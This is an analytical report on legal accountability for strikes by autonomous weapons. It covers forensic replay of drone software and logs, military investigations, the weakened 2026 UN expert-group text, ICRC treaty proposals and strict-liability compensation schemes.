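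The investigators first copy the log and the software. They then compute each file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the software's fingerprint matches one that officials recorded when they approved it, the drone carried the approved version. Next, the investigators run the copied software on the unchanged log. If the drone recorded a score of 0.95 for the water tank but the copy gives 0.40, they have the wrong version, the wrong settings or an incomplete log, and they need to find out which before going further.

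If the scores match, they change one thing at a time. They might edit out the lorry, correct the threshold or use the previous version of the network. If the previous version would have ignored the tank, they should find out who released the update. Experts for both sides should attend, as they did at the night experiment on the Albanian coast.

A replay can also mislead. If the camera had a cracked lens, the log contains the blurred picture, so the software will repeat the attack and the drone may appear to have had no fault. Investigators would need to compare the picture with one from an undamaged camera. In a real flight, a different score might have sent the drone along a different path, and the log contains no pictures from that path. Investigators would then need a simulation, which may have errors of its own. Even a perfect replay of the software would not show what the commander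 knew.

The party that holds the log could also alter it before handing it over. A fingerprint of the log can expose this only if someone independent received the fingerprint before that party had a reason to change the log.

### Destroyed and secret evidence

An exploding drone usually destroys its own sensor log, and a drone without a radio link cannot send a copy beforehand. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that the onboard computer was readable. Bo and colleagues mention proposals to fit civilian autonomous vehicles with recorders like those in aircraft, but a recorder that could survive a warhead might be too heavy for a small drone.

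The army's copies of the software, settings and orders survive the explosion, as does the training data at the supplier's office, so an army that says the evidence was destroyed with the drone is only partly right.

Armies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an enemy with a copy of the network could work out how to fool it. But a court could appoint experts to run the replay in private and report only the scores and the changes that affected them. A state that offered this would have a good argument against any adverse inference. Russia made no comparable offer over MH17, and its refusals concerned soldiers' identities and testimony, not the design of a radar.

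In a criminal trial, secrecy may protect a guilty commander by leaving prosecutors without proof. It may also harm an innocent operator if the best evidence of a broken part is in a log the army will not release.

### Who investigates?

Under the Geneva Conventions, states must search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them to trial, whatever their nationality. They must also suppress lesser violations. Bo and colleagues point out that the treaties do not specify how to investigate, so practice varies widely, though inquiries should be independent, effective, prompt and impartial. The European Court of Human Rights considers the duty to investigate broader under human rights law than under the law of war.

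An armed force may open several kinds of inquiry into the same strike. Many forces routinely assess the damage after an attack. A safety investigation looks for technical causes, an administrative one establishes the facts and can identify failures that are not crimes, and a criminal one looks for suspects. In the United States, a technical mishap usually leads to a safety investigation, which can lead to a fuller inquiry with witnesses.

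If a spokesperson calls a strike a malfunction on the first day, the force may begin by looking for a broken part. That would be reasonable after a crash, but if the weapon made an error it had learned, engineers could examine an undamaged drone while nobody asks for the orders or the three earlier reports. Bo and colleagues favour more frequent administrative investigations for autonomous weapons, because violations may result from many small failures rather than one person's crime.

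Critics say existing military inquiries keep poor records, trust military sources over civilian ones and too often conclude that a death was a regrettable accident. They also object that investigators treat each strike as a separate event. This would be especially damaging with machine-learning systems, since the error in striking one water tank may be obvious only to someone who knows that others were struck too.

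Outsiders such as other states, the ICC and UN commissions can also investigate. But they generally depend on the state concerned to share its records, unless the Security Council has issued a binding decision.

Investigators will need the supplier's help, because its engineers may be the only people who know how to run the network properly. But those engineers could also be the ones who left out the photographs of lorries beside water tanks, so somebody else should keep the files and decide which tests to run.

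## What new rules would assign responsibility?

Under present law, the families of the four people who died at the water tank would have to prove a breach with records that the army and its supplier hold. New rules could ease that burden. States could forbid some uses of autonomous weapons, so that the launch itself would be the breach, or they could agree to pay for civilian deaths whether or not anyone was at fault. Governments at the Geneva talks have concentrated on the conduct of states and soldiers, while the idea of paying without fault comes from legal scholars.

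### What the expert group kept and dropped

The report that the UN expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 contains elements for a possible instrument, but it is not a treaty. Some clauses use "must" and others "should", but a "must" in such a report cannot create a new duty by itself, and a "should" is only advice. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate stated a few hours before the adoption that the "must" paragraphs reflect existing duties and apply to each state only as far as its own obligations go. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. Other governments may read the "must" paragraphs differently.

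The text changed a great deal in its last week. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the adoption. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the adopted report with a draft from June and finds that many safeguards had gone. Set against the December 2025 draft, the main differences are these:

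| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use prohibited | Prohibition deleted |
| Real-time learning | States should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | Deleted, according to 한겨레21, though some wording may survive |
| Modified weapons | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | Deleted |
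| Legal review of new weapons | Should | Must, according to Türkiye |
| Accountability and investigation | Accountability cannot pass to machines; states must ensure that individuals answer and must have effective ways to investigate incidents | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain, according to the group's chair |

Israel's delegation objected to the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. It argued that the law of war requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The American delegation called the clause redundant because another one already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law. According to another United Nations transcript,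 the chair later told states that the adopted measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is weaker than the prohibition, because a commander can understand that a drone is unpredictable and still launch it.

The clause on modifications probably would have covered the fuel-tank drone. When engineers retrained its network, the water tank's score rose from 0.73 to 0.93, which is arguably a significant effect on targeting. Without that clause, a lawyer has to argue that the retrained drone is a new weapon and so needs a legal review. The clause on real-time learning would not have covered the drone, because its weights do not change in flight. On learning, Türkiye's delegate said that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.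 The paragraph therefore still seems to have dealt with mission parameters that afternoon, perhaps in a narrower form.

The deletion of a clause added after December may hurt victims most. The clause would have required an autonomous weapon's operation to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of these terms were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative then offered definitions, under which traceability meant recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for learning systems, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. The adopted report contains none of the four terms, according to 한겨레21. To reconstruct a strike, investigators need the records that traceability would have required.

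The principle that accountability cannot pass to machines rules out blaming only the software, but it does not identify who should answer. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon. The December clause on investigations covers only incidents that "may involve violations" of the law of war, so a force that has already called a strike a malfunction could decide that it has nothing to investigate. The mechanisms are also internal, so the force would examine itself.

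The definition of an autonomous weapon became looser too. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the December draft required a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, whereas the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and a drone may attack it. The next attack may use a different combination. States might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon. This could help investigators reach people far from the launch site, but it would also give each of those people more people to blame.

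Governments disagree about how the safeguards were removed. Austria blamed late demands by "a few delegations". The Yeshiva World's *KILLER AI RULES WEAKENED*, summarising a Washington Post report, describes the American and Russian delegations working together privately to remove them. This account is second-hand, but the public objections fit part of it.

The adopted text would have changed very little in the case of the Zaporizhzhia deaths. The deleted clause on traceability might have given Russia a reason to keep the drone's software and settings, but not to hand them to Ukraine.

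### Two more years of talks

The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that take decisions by consensus. A protocol would be a binding addition to the treaty. Before the Review Conference in November, seven member states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

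The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draw up an "instrument", and put off deciding whether this would be binding. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

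The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Under the consensus rule, however, one opposing state could block an agreement. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. States negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions that way, but neither the United States nor Russia joined it.

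### Making the launch the breach

The ICRC wants any treaty to go beyond restating existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

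The ICRC would also limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A warship remains a military objective, but a civilian bus that became one by carrying troops may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon finds it.

These rules would assign responsibility earlier than the present law does. An official who approved a drone to attack "fuel tanks" in general would break the second rule at that moment, because many fuel tanks are civilian. Nobody would have to show that the official had foreseen the lorry beside the water tank. The rule would help less if the army had limited the drone to military fuel tanks and the drone still hit the wrong one. An army could formally comply without fixing the recognition error, so investigators would still need to ask about testing and precautions.

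The second rule would have helped a legal claim over the Zaporizhzhia strike. If investigators read the drone's code correctly, sending it to attack the propane tanks would be unlawful under the ICRC's proposal, even if the Russian army could show that Ukrainian military vehicles filled up there. Nor would anyone need to find out why the drone hit the wall. The proposed ban on targeting people would probably not apply, since the software was looking for propane tanks. Neither rule would bind Russia unless it joined the treaty.

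### Paying without proof of fault

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be strictly liable when autonomous weapons cause serious violations of the law of war, even if no person acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she proposed a broader scheme in which states would also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks.

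Under the broader scheme, the families at the water tank would receive compensation whether a hinge had snapped or the network had mistaken the tank for a fuel tank. Calling the strike a malfunction would no longer save the state any money. A soldier might also speak more freely about what went wrong if compensation did not depend on the cause, though fear of prosecution would remain.

The 1972 Space Liability Convention, the treaty behind Albader's comparison with satellites, contains a similar rule. The launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but it is liable for damage to another state's space object in orbit only if there was fault. The distinction makes sense because people on the ground, like people who live under a drone's flight path, did not choose the risk and cannot easily investigate the failure.

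The convention's best-known test came on 24 January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed just over 6 million Canadian dollars for part of the cost of finding and removing it. Canada did not need to show that Soviet engineers had been careless. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million dollars, without admitting liability.

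So even an absolute duty to pay produced only about half the claim, after more than three years of diplomacy. This was also an easy case, because nobody died in the crash, the debris plainly came from one satellite, and the two countries were at peace. If they had not settled, either could have asked for a claims commission, but its award would have been only a recommendation unless both had agreed to be bound. Only states can bring claims under the convention, so individual victims may depend on a government to claim for them.

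War would make each of these problems worse. An enemy government is unlikely to pay voluntarily, and its courts may refuse to hear foreign victims' claims. If only autonomous weapons carried strict liability, an army could deny that a drone was autonomous, and the families would again have to argue about its software. The army might also switch to less accurate weapons, for which it would owe nothing when they killed civilians. Crootof's broader scheme avoids these last two problems by covering all weapons, but it would be far more expensive for states and so harder for them to accept.

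Having to pay compensation might not make armies more careful. Suppose that an army's drones are expected to kill ten civilians by mistake next year, and that retraining the software for $2 million would prevent six of those deaths. At $249,000 per death, roughly the average for Iranian victims in the settlement over flight 655, retraining would save the army about $1.5 million in compensation. An army that cared only about money would not retrain unless compensation exceeded about $333,000 per death. Even then, the incentive is weak if the treasury pays and the commander's budget stays the same.

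Strict liability has one advantage over a fault rule. Under a fault rule, an army that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing for the four deaths that still occur after retraining. Strict liability would make it pay for those too, which gives it a reason to send fewer drones over villages.

Some people object that such a compensation scheme puts a price on civilians' lives and lets rich states buy permission to kill. That is a good reason to keep criminal trials and the ban on unlawful attacks alongside the payments, but it doesn't justify leaving families with nothing. Armies already make ex gratia payments for deaths, and they choose the amounts themselves. Another objection is that if compensation were based on lost earnings, states would pay less for killing poor farmers than for killing bankers. A fixed minimum for each death would deal with this.

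A more practical danger is that an army would pay quickly and never look for the cause. The water-tank families could receive their money while the army kept flying the same drone, with the same fault, over other villages. A strict liability scheme would therefore need a separate duty to investigate.

A rule limited to harm from a machine's choice of target might not cover the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone reportedly crashed before its software was due to choose a target. A rule covering all harm from autonomous weapons would cover them, and the victims' families could claim compensation without knowing whether a part had failed or an operator had set the route too low. They would still need a way to make Russia pay.

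### The case for leaving the law alone

At the September meeting where the chair presented the report, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Türkiye wants neither a binding instrument nor a requirement of constant human control.

This position has a better argument behind it than the interests of the states that make these weapons. The law already forbids attacks on civilians, requires feasible precautions and makes states answer for their forces. Its rules are general enough to cover future weapons, whereas a treaty written around today's drones could soon be out of date. New rules might also imply that conduct they do not mention is allowed. A government that ignores the present ban on attacking civilian objects may well ignore a more detailed one. The Zaporizhzhia example supports that last point, because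 if the petrol station was an ordinary civilian one, sending a drone to attack it was already unlawful.

But the negotiations suggest that the law is less clear than this argument implies. The United States wanted to drop the clause on anticipating effects because it repeated an existing duty, while Israel objected that it went beyond existing law, and they cannot both be right. If two experienced armed forces disagree about whether attackers must be able to foresee what a weapon will do, a commander cannot settle the question by reading the current rules.

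Detailed rules would probably help most with armies that intend to obey the law. A treaty would not have stopped a government determined to hit petrol stations, but it could require an army that had just retrained its drone to have the new version reviewed before the next launch. It could also specify which records the army must keep if the drone then hit a water tank.
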